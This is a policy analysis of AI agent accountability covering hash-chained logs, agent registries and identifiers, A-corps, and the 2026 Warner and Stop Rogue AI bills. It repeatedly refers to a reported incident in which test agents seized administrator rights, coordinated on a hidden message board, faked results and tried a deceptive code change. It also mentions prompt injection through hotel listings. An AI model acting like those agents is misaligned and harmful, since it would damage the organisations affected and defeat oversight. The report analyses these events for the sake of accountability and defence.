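At the end of the day the travel firm sends the last fingerprint, 44, to an outside auditor. Later, a dishonest employee changes the second payment to €20. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 63 for that record, which does not match the stored 66. The employee can replace the 66 with 63, but the third fingerprint then comes out as 48. The employee can replace the stored 44 with 48 as well, but the auditor still has 44. Deleting the second record would also change the final number.

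The toy formula is easy to cheat, since a second payment of €23 gives the same fingerprint as one of €120. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, which turns the whole record into a 256-bit number. Nobody has published a practical way to find a different record with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The outside copy matters as much as the formula, because a firm that holds every copy of the fingerprints can alter a record and recalculate all the later ones.

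By 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that ran the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents only on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered old messages, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly sent fingerprints of the entries to a system the agents could not reach, METR could have checked whether anyone had later changed them.

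A hash chain would not have exposed the faked results, because the agents faked them before the transcript recorded them. The chain would have preserved "SPOOFTEST" just as it would a genuine result. A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, because the records before and after it still fit together. Detecting either one requires another record from a source that the agent does not control. Hugging Face had such a record in its platform logs, and the bank would have one in the scam case.

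### Whether the proposed measures would have helped

Two United States bills cite the break-in, but a register of deployed products would not have listed these agents. OpenAI was testing them internally, and the prototype that did most of the damage was never a product. A licence required only for deployment would not have covered them either. A register entry for GPT-5.6 Sol would have shown only that the model existed, which Hugging Face could have learned from OpenAI's website. OpenAI's own inventory of running tests could have been more useful, if staff could act on it. Since the attack, the company has been building tools to find and stop all agents of a given type, or all those working on a given task.

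Agent identifiers might have shortened the search for the culprit. The OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's evidence served as an identifier by accident. Speed mattered because the agents were still active inside OpenAI after Hugging Face had shut them out, and on 19 July they gained control of more of OpenAI's systems. But an identifier that OpenAI attached to traffic leaving its network would probably not have reached Hugging Face, because the agents went through stolen accounts and an outside machine.

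Real-time monitoring had the best chance of preventing the attack. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible given how explicit the agents were, but it is the company's own judgement, made afterwards.

A security tool had flagged suspicious activity earlier, on 27 June, and OpenAI staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed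 to act on. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

A duty to report the 5 July compromise might have led someone outside OpenAI to question the restart. But the known damage was then confined to OpenAI's own research systems, so the duty would have applied only if it covered dangerous events that had not yet harmed anyone else.

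### Storing logs and reading them

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each makes 2,000 calls a day to models or tools, and each call adds 5 kB to the log, or several hundred words. That produces 20 million records and 100 GB a day, or about 18 TB in six months. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte per month, storing the full six months of logs would cost about $365 a month. Logs that repeat everything the model reads at each call could be a hundred times larger, which would raise the bill to about $36,500 a month. That would be a significant expense, but probably a manageable one for a company of this size.

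Reading the logs is much harder. At ten seconds per record, one day's log would take about 55,000 hours to read, or an eight-hour shift for nearly 7,000 people. Investigators can search for the relevant part, as METR did, but the 1,300 transcripts that remained were far too long for three people to read. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). METR had AI agents do most of the reading and estimates that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. The same sum would pay to store the smaller log in the illustration for about 90 years.

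METR's reading of the logs was also unreliable. One of its AI agents missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third played down an agent's deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code. METR expects that other errors remain. Its AI agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that its own agents had misled it. It still believes that it could not have completed the investigation in the time available without them.

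Investigators may also struggle to find a model that will analyze attack logs. When Hugging Face sent its logs to leading hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access without those safeguards. A small firm or a regulator would need to arrange either a self-hosted model or this kind of access before an attack.

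METR spent part of its limited time estimating when each action took place and working out which agent had written which message. Logging both facts from the start would have made that work unnecessary. In the illustration, an eight-byte timestamp on every record would add only 160 MB a day.

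## Registries that hide the owner's name and registries modelled on company law

Investigators connected the July 2026 break-in to OpenAI partly through a server name that happened to appear in Hugging Face's evidence. A registry of agents would provide such a link by design, because it would record which person or company is responsible for each agent. But if every shop and website could look up that record, people who use agents would lose much of their privacy. Several proposals since 2024 aim to make agents traceable without this loss of privacy, and some borrow from company law to decide who pays when an agent does harm.

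### Identifiers for single instances

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) develop in detail the identifiers that the 2024 visibility proposal had sketched. They would give one to each instance, which they define roughly as a single user's chat session with an AI system. They compare these identifiers to the tail number on a Boeing 747, which can be used to look up that particular plane's incidents and repairs.

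Each ID would combine a unique identifier with information like that on an agent card. For a first version, the paper suggests including the developer's system card, a database of the system's past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or that it created.

Existing access tokens usually identify a user or device to one service, so if the same faulty agent floods a railway and a hotel chain with bad requests, neither company can tell from its token that the same agent is responsible. An agent could state its name, but anyone can copy a name. The recipient of an ID therefore needs protection against people who alter it in transit, forge a new one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures expose forgeries. To stop people reusing a genuine ID, the paper suggests cryptographically binding it to the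 output it accompanies.

An agent's user gains little from presenting an ID unless somebody asks for one. *IDs for AI Systems* expects governments, service providers and other counterparties to ask. A government could make banks demand IDs for large transfers to help it investigate fraud. An online service could limit how many requests an unidentified agent may make. Businesses and personal AI assistants could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, much as browsers warn people about websites without HTTPS encryption. HTTPS became normal without central enforcement, largely because browser makers and search engines pushed for it.

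The paper itself recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. It also claims only modest benefits for IDs. In its example of an agent that makes scam phone calls, police could try to trace the agent through internet providers, so IDs might only save them time.

A lasting identifier also lets companies track the agent. They could record the identifier wherever the agent goes and combine their records, as advertisers do with cookies.

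### A different identifier for each counterparty

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published a design in August that addresses this problem. It came out of a workshop that month with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. A third-party registry would record which legal person stands behind an agent and issue pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which do not reveal who that person is. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each website receives a different identifier for the same user. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifiers to licence plates, which mean little on their own but let others trace the owner through a registry. The comparison is inexact because a plate looks the same to everyone.

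A registry can produce such identifiers by feeding the agent's internal number, the counterparty's name and a secret into a hash function. The railway might get the identifier 7F3A and the hotel chain C09E. The railway would recognise the agent when it returned, because the same inputs always give the same result. The two companies could not tell from the identifiers that they had dealt with the same agent, but the registry could, because it holds the secret.

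The registry would also hold a profile of each agent, normally listing its components, provider, test results and principal, what it may do, and who authorised it. Counterparties could query parts of the profile. A neutral third party would hold sensitive data in escrow and release it only through legal process after an agent had caused harm.

Suppose the travel firm from the earlier sections registers its ticket-buying agent (the details are invented). The firm proves its identity with company documents, and the registry records it as the responsible legal person. According to its profile, the agent may buy rail tickets for up to €2,000 per order until 31 December. The firm's name goes into escrow.

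On 3 March the agent orders 12 tickets for €1,800 and presents the identifier 7F3A. Because the order is fairly large, the railway asks the registry whether the identifier is valid and whether the agent may spend €1,800 on tickets, though it could have checked only the validity or ignored the identifier. The registry confirms both, and the railway sells the tickets without learning which firm is behind the agent.

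The agent has booked the wrong month. The customer disputes the card payment, and the card company takes the €1,800 back from the railway after the train has left with 12 empty seats. The railway shows a court its order records and the identifier, and asks who the buyer was. The court orders the firm's name released, but not its other purchases or the customer's travel history. The railway can now bill the firm or sue it.

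This works in theory, but a court application could easily cost more than €1,800. For small disputes, the railway would need something cheaper, such as a registry that forwards claims to the firm without naming it. Disclosure also doesn't establish fault, which only logs could do, as in the scam case.

Even when agents use pseudonyms, companies could match their records using other details, since many train tickets carry passengers' names and parcels need an address. Pseudonyms protect people best when agents compare prices or buy something digital. If companies check every identifier with the registry in real time, the registry also learns which companies each agent deals with.

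Hadfield and colleagues think the scheme could start without new legislation or a new government body, unlike the register that one United States bill would place at the Federal Trade Commission. Companies would adopt it using standards that already exist or are under development, and checking the registry would be optional. Hadfield had earlier proposed a legal duty to check. Dropping that duty makes the scheme much easier to start, but it also means the registry cannot reliably stop an agent by cancelling its entry, since a railway that never checks will not notice the cancellation.

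### Registration that creates something like a company

Knowing the owner's name is of limited use if the owner cannot pay. The legal scholar Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would make registration the act that creates a new legal object, as filing the right papers creates a company. His scheme has three tiers:

- **Basic registration** gives the agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
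- **Standard registration** creates the legal object, with defined attributes, and offers legal protections to encourage owners to join. Werbach takes limited liability from company law as the incentive. It normally means that owners can lose what they put into the company but not their other assets. As a backstop against abuse, courts could "pierce the veil" and hold owners personally responsible.
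- **Full registration** also requires a surety bond and a Ricardian contract. A surety bond guarantees payment to others if the registrant fails to meet its obligations. Werbach would post it through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it under set conditions. A Ricardian contract is an agreement that people can read as a legal text and software can process. Here it would govern disputes.

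Full registration could solve the railway's problem with legal costs. The railway could claim the €1,800 from the bond, under a procedure that the travel firm had accepted in advance, and might never have to go to court.

Werbach expects the registry to supply the information that insurers need to cover agents. Cheaper or better cover would presumably attract more owners, whose agents would provide more information. He describes this as a self-sustaining cycle that does not depend on government mandates. However, legislators or courts would still have to grant the limited liability that makes the scheme attractive, because a private registry cannot stop an injured stranger from suing an owner.

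The blockchain also complicates enforcement. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an existing design for blockchain registries of agents, is meant to give each agent a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier". This would help customers find the same agent again, but it would also make it harder for a court to remove a fraudulent agent's entry, unless the designers gave some authority the power to cancel entries.

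*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) takes the analogy with companies further by proposing an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An agent would act for the A-corp by signing with a cryptographic key. The agent holding the main key could issue tokens with narrower powers to others, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A public registry would record the owners and the matching public keys, so that a shop's software could check a signature.

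The A-corp proposal is not entirely consistent on privacy. The public record would show changes of ownership, and A-corps would publicly tie AI actions to known humans. But the proposal also compares an A-corp's credential to a payment card, whose issuing bank names the cardholder only when legal process compels it. A legislator would have to choose between naming owners publicly and disclosing their names only under legal process.

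Two governments are already considering companies run by AI. A bill before Argentina's Congress would create a "non-human corporation", which could have human shareholders but would not need any, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. The bill therefore lacks Arbel and his co-authors' requirement for an identifiable human owner, which is what makes an A-corp traceable.

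A draft Delaware bill of June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would allow "artificial intelligence companies" inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Delaware AIC* that these companies could sign contracts, own property and be sued. In October, the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The plan was still a proposal in mid-November, when Quinn (2026) identified transparency as a major open question in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

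### The objection that a record does not bind the agent

In the disputed purchase, the registry correctly confirmed that the agent could spend €1,800, but the agent bought tickets for the wrong month. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a general weakness in current technical protocols. They can show that an agent exists and that some system gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority it acted under was valid. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap". For example, an employee might have set up the travel firm's agent without the right to approve such spending.

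They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would also register agents and tie them to identified legal persons. But each registered agent would carry "smart legal instruments" as well, meaning contracts and similar documents in a form that software can evaluate. While the agent operates, the software would test each act against these instruments and the law then in force. Revoking the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". An instrument requiring the travel date to match the customer's request could have stopped the mistaken order.

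Software can easily check a clause that requires comparing two dates or enforcing a spending limit. A clause such as "buy only at a reasonable price" needs judgement, and a program that judges prices can make the same kinds of mistake as the agent it is checking. AULA provides for both kinds of clause. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical validation among their open questions, and they count participants outside the framework among its limits. They make a good case that registration leaves something out, but they have not yet shown that their replacement works.

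### Choosing what to register

These schemes need to define what counts as one agent, and there are several candidates. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent and the running process. One configured agent may run as thousands of processes at once.

To see what this does to a register, suppose a company builds one shopping agent on another developer's model and supplies it to 50 firms. The firms' customers together start 1,000 new instances an hour. (All the figures are invented.)

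| What the register lists | Entries in this example | What an entry shows after a bad order | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 1, shared with every other product built on the model | Who trained the model | Who built the agent, who ran it and for whom |
| Product | 1 | Who built the agent | Which firm ran it and for whom |
| Deployment | 50 | Which firm ran it, and with what permissions | Which task went wrong and for which customer |
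| Instance | 24,000 a day | Which running copy placed the order, and possibly for whom | What the copy read and did, which requires a log |

Over a year, this product alone would generate 8.76 million instance entries, or one every 3.6 seconds. Computers could handle that. Arbel and colleagues point out that Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, serves more than four billion certificate checks a day. Any step that needs a person would be difficult at this volume. If an official spent two minutes on each entry, one day's entries would take 800 hours, or a full shift for 100 people.

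A product entry needs almost no upkeep, but it cannot identify the person an agent is acting for, because that person changes with every task. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu want the profile to include this person, the principal, so their design needs to register something more specific than a product.

Registering deployments looks like the best compromise. Each of the 50 firms would register once and receive a key, which it would use to sign a short-lived identifier for each instance, much as an A-corp would issue tokens. The railway could verify the signature, and the details of each instance would stay in the firm's own records. A dishonest firm might keep no records, so this approach also needs a duty to keep logs.

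Signed identifiers would also make checks faster. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. Arbel and his co-authors expect an online check against a registry to take 100 to 300 milliseconds, longer than the shortest-lived agents would exist. A railway that already had the firm's public key could check a signature without contacting the registry for each new instance.

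Many companies would have to reorganise before they could do any of this. According to figures collected by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key, the firm itself may not know which one placed an order.

### Copies, forks and mergers

Software can make an exact copy of an agent in moments, or split one agent into versions that develop separately. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes rules for several such cases. An instance that a user saves and later reloads keeps its ID, because its past incidents may still be relevant. If a conversation branches, each branch gets a new ID linked to the common ancestor. A composite of several instances gets a new ID linked to each of them. A system that someone has trained further gets a new system identifier linked to the old one.

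These rules work only when the deployer can detect what has happened. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session, and the deployer will see only a new instance with no history. A user can also combine the outputs of two agents on a private computer without either deployer noticing. An agent with many complaints against it could therefore start again with a clean record. The deployer could look for suspiciously similar inputs, but according to the paper, such invasive checks are appropriate only in high-stakes fields.

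Copying also undermines spending limits. Otsuka and colleagues describe a delegation rule under which each step may narrow an agent's permissions but never widen them. Suppose the travel firm's agent, with its €2,000 limit, creates five sub-agents and gives each a limit of €1,900. Every step follows the rule, but together the sub-agents can spend €9,500. To prevent this, the firm or its bank would have to count all the sub-agents' purchases against a single budget.

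If the travel firm's agent and a hotel's agent merged to sell package holidays, an ID with links to both would show where the new agent came from, but not whose bond covers a ruined holiday. The two owners would have to agree on that beforehand.

The A-corp avoids the need to count agents. Whatever an agent signs with the A-corp's credentials is the A-corp's act, however many copies were involved, and the A-corp cannot claim that a sub-agent exceeded its authority. This is simple for victims, but it seems to leave the owner with the loss if a thief steals the key. *IDs for AI Systems*, by contrast, argues that an ID should not be the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation, because attackers can misuse IDs. It also raises a concern about innocent users who lack the means to defend themselves. The A-corp's strict rule seems reasonable for a company with security staff, but harsh for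 an individual whose shopping assistant has been hijacked.

Arbel and his co-authors also expect the A-corp to influence the agents themselves. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp should avoid fines and share their keys only with agents they trust. This economic argument has no experiments to support it. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson see a gap between the entity that pays for a decision and whatever made it, which is a temporary mixture of model, code and context. The owner has a reason to be careful in either case, and that may be the more dependable incentive for now.

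A draft posted with the IETF, an internet standards body, would make new identities expensive at its higher tiers. Each identity there needs its own physical device, attested by the manufacturer, so an owner who wanted 1,000 identities would normally have to buy 1,000 devices. That would deter people from creating fake identities in bulk, but it would not stop 1,000 copies of an agent from working behind a single identity.

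### Who would register without being forced to

Cowen and Pearson propose that "untethered" agents, which nobody can usefully trace to a responsible person or institution, post capital to register. They also suggest making businesses liable for dealing with unregistered agents. They admit that an agent with a reason to evade the system probably could, by using private hardware or stolen credentials, so registration would mainly cover agents that were already fairly law-abiding.

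Broughel replies that this is true of regulation generally. Criminals open bank accounts with false papers, but that is no reason for banks to stop asking for identification. He would judge a scheme by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. This is a fair answer for a scheme backed by penalties but less convincing for a voluntary one, because a shop that sells to an unregistered agent makes a sale and risks only a dispute it cannot pursue.

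A voluntary scheme can also attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A dubious site has more to gain from certification than a trusted site does. An agent registry that only confirms that a legal person exists would invite the same problem, because a shell company can have genuine papers.

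Werbach's incentive could make this worse. Limited liability is worth most to an owner who expects to cause more harm than the bond will cover. Insurers could charge such owners more, but only if they can identify them.

Arbel and his co-authors think voluntary adoption will fall short for four reasons. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had the chance to check its registration. Some agents will present false credentials. Some buyers and sellers want anonymity because their business is illegal, and others would prefer not to ask. The proposal would eventually require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check that they have. A lighter version would cover only fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

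HTTPS remains the best precedent for adoption without a mandate, but a handful of browser makers could warn nearly everyone on the web about sites that didn't use it. No group of companies has quite that position between agents and shops, although the large payment networks may come close.

### When the harm exceeds the bond

Suppose a fully registered agent has a bond of €50,000 and sells worthless tickets to 200 people for €1,000 each, €200,000 in total. If the victims share the bond equally, each gets €250 back. They can pursue the registered entity's other assets for the remaining €150,000, and after that they must persuade a court to make the owner pay personally. Arbel and his co-authors note that courts may do this when owners have put too little money into a company or used it to hide fraud. But an owner who planned the fraud may have spent the money before the victims can bring a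 case.

A bond that is too small also weakens the incentive to take care. Cowen and Pearson cite what the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem, in which liability deters people only up to the value of the assets they can lose. An owner with €50,000 at stake has no more financial reason to prevent a €200,000 loss than a €50,000 one.

Raising the bond to €200,000 would cover this case. If a guarantor charged 2% a year, the owner's annual cost would rise from €1,000 to €4,000, which would probably be affordable for the travel firm but not for a hobbyist. Cowen and Pearson warn that very high requirements drive activity to places with weaker rules. It is also unclear how large a bond would be enough, because if one bond covers a product with 24,000 new instances a day, a single fault can produce thousands of claims before anyone stops the agent.

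Insurance is normally a cheaper way to cover large, rare losses, because many policyholders share them. It works badly when losses arrive together, as they might if all 50 firms in the earlier example used the same faulty model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that insurers' exposure to agents is largely unpriced within existing policies and that exclusions are growing. It also finds that agents are becoming harder to insure, because their capabilities appear to be improving faster than their reliability.

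Werbach's cycle is hard to start because insurers need records of many agents before they can set sensible prices, while owners have little reason to register until insurance or legal protection makes it worthwhile. The cycle could start if a bank required full registration for any agent that makes large transfers, or if a law required it for the riskiest uses only.

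## Two United States bills of 2026 on agent registers and inventories

Two bills in the United States Congress would give lists of agents some legal force. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a register at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. The register would cover only providers whose agents act for consumers on the largest online platforms. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out how organisations should list and control the agents on their own systems. It would not create a central register.

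### A competition bill with a register inside it

The stated purpose of Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is to "promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs". Warner worries that a dominant platform could hamper other companies' agents and steer people towards its own, according to his office's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026). In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Goodman (2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer. She could choose an independent agent to manage her purchases, and Amazon would have to deal with it on fair terms. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served her interests. Goodman compares this to a 1968 ruling that made the American telephone monopoly let customers attach their own devices to its network.

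Warner published the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on 29 June and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed the introduced bill and describes the same main parts that were in the draft, though some details may have changed.

The draft uses the term "custodial user agent" for software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The arrangement must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable by the user. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Shops, social media, personal finance services and AI services can all qualify. Each large platform would have to maintain an interface that lets agents do what users can do themselves, such as buying things, posting or changing account settings.

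### Who has to register, and before doing what

The provider, meaning whoever operates or offers the agent, must register with the FTC before any of its agents uses a large platform's interface.

Suppose the travel firm from the earlier sections serves American customers. Its agent can buy train tickets without anyone registering, because the railway is too small to count as a large platform. But the firm has to register before the agent can book hotels on a site with 60 million American customers. The FTC may let the firm register by self-attestation, which means declaring that it meets the terms. The FTC or an approved certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft requires registration before access, but not a finished evaluation, so the agent could apparently start booking hotels as soon as the firm registers, and the FTC might find a problem five months later.

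The register would therefore leave out most of the agents in this field. It would not cover coding agents, agents that companies use internally, agents that deal only with smaller websites, or the test agents that attacked Hugging Face. Warner cited that attack when he introduced the bill, but he had released the draft ten days before the attack began. Another of his bills, the Secure AI Development Act, is more relevant to the attack. According to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), a release from his office, it would require developers to test the most advanced models in a secure environment before deployment and would set up voluntary incident reporting.

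Agents can avoid the register even on a large platform. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user. The bill creates a separate means of access for agents but leaves ordinary user access unchanged. Some agents in the AI Agent Index already pass for an ordinary Chrome browser, so this workaround is practical.

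Unlike most voluntary registries, this one would still give providers a reason to register, because registered providers get a right of access to platforms. A platform that turns away a registered provider's agent on security grounds has to explain why, report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem (the draft suggests 14 days). The provider can also appeal, and the FTC can order the platform to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary.

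The refusal reports would be public, with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. They could be more informative than the register because they would describe how particular agents fell short of a platform's security standards, which is information the Index almost entirely lacks.

The register's contents are less clear. The summary *AI AGENT Act*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". The law firm DLA Piper, in *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), expects it to track designations as well, which would presumably show which users had chosen which agents. The draft only requires providers to register. The difference matters for privacy because the government could learn who the travel firm's customers are from a list of designations, but only that the firm exists from a list of providers. Platforms don't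 need the list of designations, because they only have to check that a provider is registered and that a request really comes from a user. The draft directs NIST to find or develop technical standards for both checks.

### An agent built for personal use

Someone who builds a shopping agent for their own use could register, and would have to before the agent used a large platform's interface. The draft's definition of a provider includes "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf".

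The rest of the bill is poorly suited to a hobbyist who runs their own agent. Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as assuming that consumers get their agents from other companies. The right of access covers agents "offered by" a provider, and a hobbyist doesn't offer their agent to anyone. Read strictly, the bill would require the hobbyist to register for access that it does not grant, which is probably a drafting mistake because such a rule would have little point. The hobbyist would also owe themselves a duty of loyalty and have to show themselves their own records on request.

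Including hobbyists could also overwhelm the FTC. If 1% of a platform's 50 million customers ran their own agents, the FTC would receive 500,000 registrations. Evaluating them within 180 days, at one hour each, would take about 500 full-time staff. Self-attestation would remove most of that work, but the register would then contain only unverified statements. Exempting people who run a single agent for themselves might make more sense, provided that they kept the right of access.

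### Records, certificates and removal

A custodial user agent must keep real-time records of the actions it takes for the user. The user can ask to see these records or tell the agent to delete them. The records are useful to a customer whose agent books the wrong month, because she can compare what the agent did with what she asked for.

It works badly for the bogus investment fund in the 2024 proposal, where the user may be the fraudster and could have the agent delete its records before anyone complained. The FTC would have its usual powers to investigate, but it couldn't recover a deleted log, and the draft sets no minimum period for keeping logs.

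The agent and its provider have other duties. The agent must protect the user's data, must not use it for advertising, and must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It may not hand its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. Users cannot waive these protections. The agent also may not act to "benefit the custodial user agent" at the user's expense. This wording is odd because software gains nothing from a transaction such as a hotel booking, so the FTC would presumably read it as the provider's benefit.

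The FTC could recognise independent bodies to certify providers. A certified provider would be presumed to comply, though an accuser could rebut this with evidence. No single provider or platform could own or control a certifier, or supply most of its revenue, but this is a weak test of independence. A certifier that got 2% of its revenue from each of 50 clients would pass, yet it would still lose money whenever it refused to certify one. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, had much the same incentive. The draft does require certifiers to assess providers periodically, so a lot would depend on whether the FTC checked those assessments.

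The FTC can remove a provider from the register if the provider or one of its agents breaks these duties. The draft is unclear about whether a single violation is enough. One clause allows removal if an agent "has violated" a duty, while another holds the provider responsible for "a pattern or practice of violations". Agents make mistakes often enough that the difference could decide whether a cautious company registers. Removal applies to the whole provider, so a firm with one faulty hotel agent would lose access for its shopping agent too.

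CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* notes that the FTC could not bar platforms from dealing with providers that fail its standards. Under the draft, a platform "may" shut out an unregistered provider's agents but does not have to, so removal from the register is a weaker way to stop an agent than in Hadfield's proposal, which included a legal duty to check. An unregistered provider that used the interface anyway would be breaking the law and could face a fine.

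The fines could be large, because the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. Suppose the travel firm's agent steers 3,000 customers to worse hotels that pay the firm a commission. At an assumed $100 per violation, the firm would owe $300,000, compared with $100 if the FTC counted the scheme as one violation.

### Whether the records can do what the bill needs

Goodman doubts that the technology is ready for the bill. She thinks the bill depends on reliable records of what an agent did and why, a dependable way for the user to withdraw consent, and better privacy and security controls than any now available. Like Kolt, she does not trust an agent's written reasoning to explain its behaviour. She adds that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. She takes Warner's decision to start with a discussion draft as a tacit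 admission that the technology is not ready.

The objection is right about the agent's reasons, but the draft requires records only of "actions taken on the user's behalf", and ordinary software can record that an agent opened a page, chose a room and paid $240. The duty of loyalty is the difficult part. Goodman points out that an agent has to infer what its user wants, and that an honest wrong guess can look much like favouritism.

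One customer's log can rarely show whether an agent chose a more expensive hotel by mistake or because the hotel paid commission, but a thousand customers' logs might. If the agent chose a hotel that paid commission in 400 bookings where a cheaper room of the same standard was available, and almost never made the opposite mistake, an auditor would not need to know its reasoning. Each user can see only their own records, so this check would depend on a certifier or the FTC asking the provider for the full set.

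Goodman partly answers her own objection by arguing that a law can come before the technology it needs if public institutions can push that technology forward. She was the lead author of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, on how government could support independent auditing of AI. The bill gives some of the work of advancing the technology to NIST, which would have 180 days to identify open protocols for limited and revocable permissions, for checking registration and for auditable records. Where no protocol exists, NIST would have to develop and publish a model standard within the same 180 days, which is a tight deadline if Goodman is right about the state of the technology.

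### Whether the FTC is the right body

The register would give the FTC a good deal of discretion over companies' businesses. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Goodman expects a more politicised FTC as a result, and thinks the registration requirement in particular may assume too much independence on the agency's part. For example, the FTC could evaluate a friendly company's registration in a week and leave a rival's until the 180th day, or remove a provider for a fault it overlooks in others.

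Certifiers offer some protection because they can also evaluate registrations, and the FTC would need evidence to rebut a certificate. But the FTC decides which certifiers to recognise, and only the FTC can remove a provider.

The opposite worry is that the FTC would do too little. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, dissented in 2024 when the agency penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (October 2026) that Ferguson thought punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers. The article also reports that consumer protection law already makes companies liable for what their autonomous agents do. The FTC can therefore already pursue a dishonest travel firm, but the bill would help the agency find the firm and give it specific duties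 to enforce.

Neither existing law nor the bill settles who pays for an honest mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that is much more expensive than expected. The bill does not divide such losses among the customer, the hotel, the platform and the provider, or settle when an agent can legally bind its user. It leaves part of the problem to a group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals on harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The firm also notes that opening the largest platforms to outside agents gives attackers another way in, and that an attacker can hide instructions in a hotel listing to trick an agent into making an unauthorised purchase.

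### The Stop Rogue AI Act and the inventory

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill starts from a different problem, which is that organisations often don't know which agents are running on their own networks. An employee may have started one, or one may have arrived inside a supplier's software. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), lists what the NIST standards would help an organisation do:

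- find every agent on its systems and keep a continuous inventory of them;
- verify who built and who operates each agent, with evidence beyond "a vendor’s word";
- monitor agents in real time for data theft, for behaviour outside their approved limits, and for prompt injection, in which outsiders plant instructions in material the agent reads;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

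Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the standards should cover "tamper-proof" logs, though "tamper-evident" would be more accurate. NIST would have a year after the bill is enacted to write the standards.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Gottheimer's office says federal agencies and contractors would have to follow them when buying and deploying agents, while Axios reports only that the bill would push contractors bidding for new deals to meet them. Either way, the effect could spread beyond government work, because a company that builds an inventory to win a federal contract would probably include the rest of its network. NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency would also add the standards to existing security guidance.

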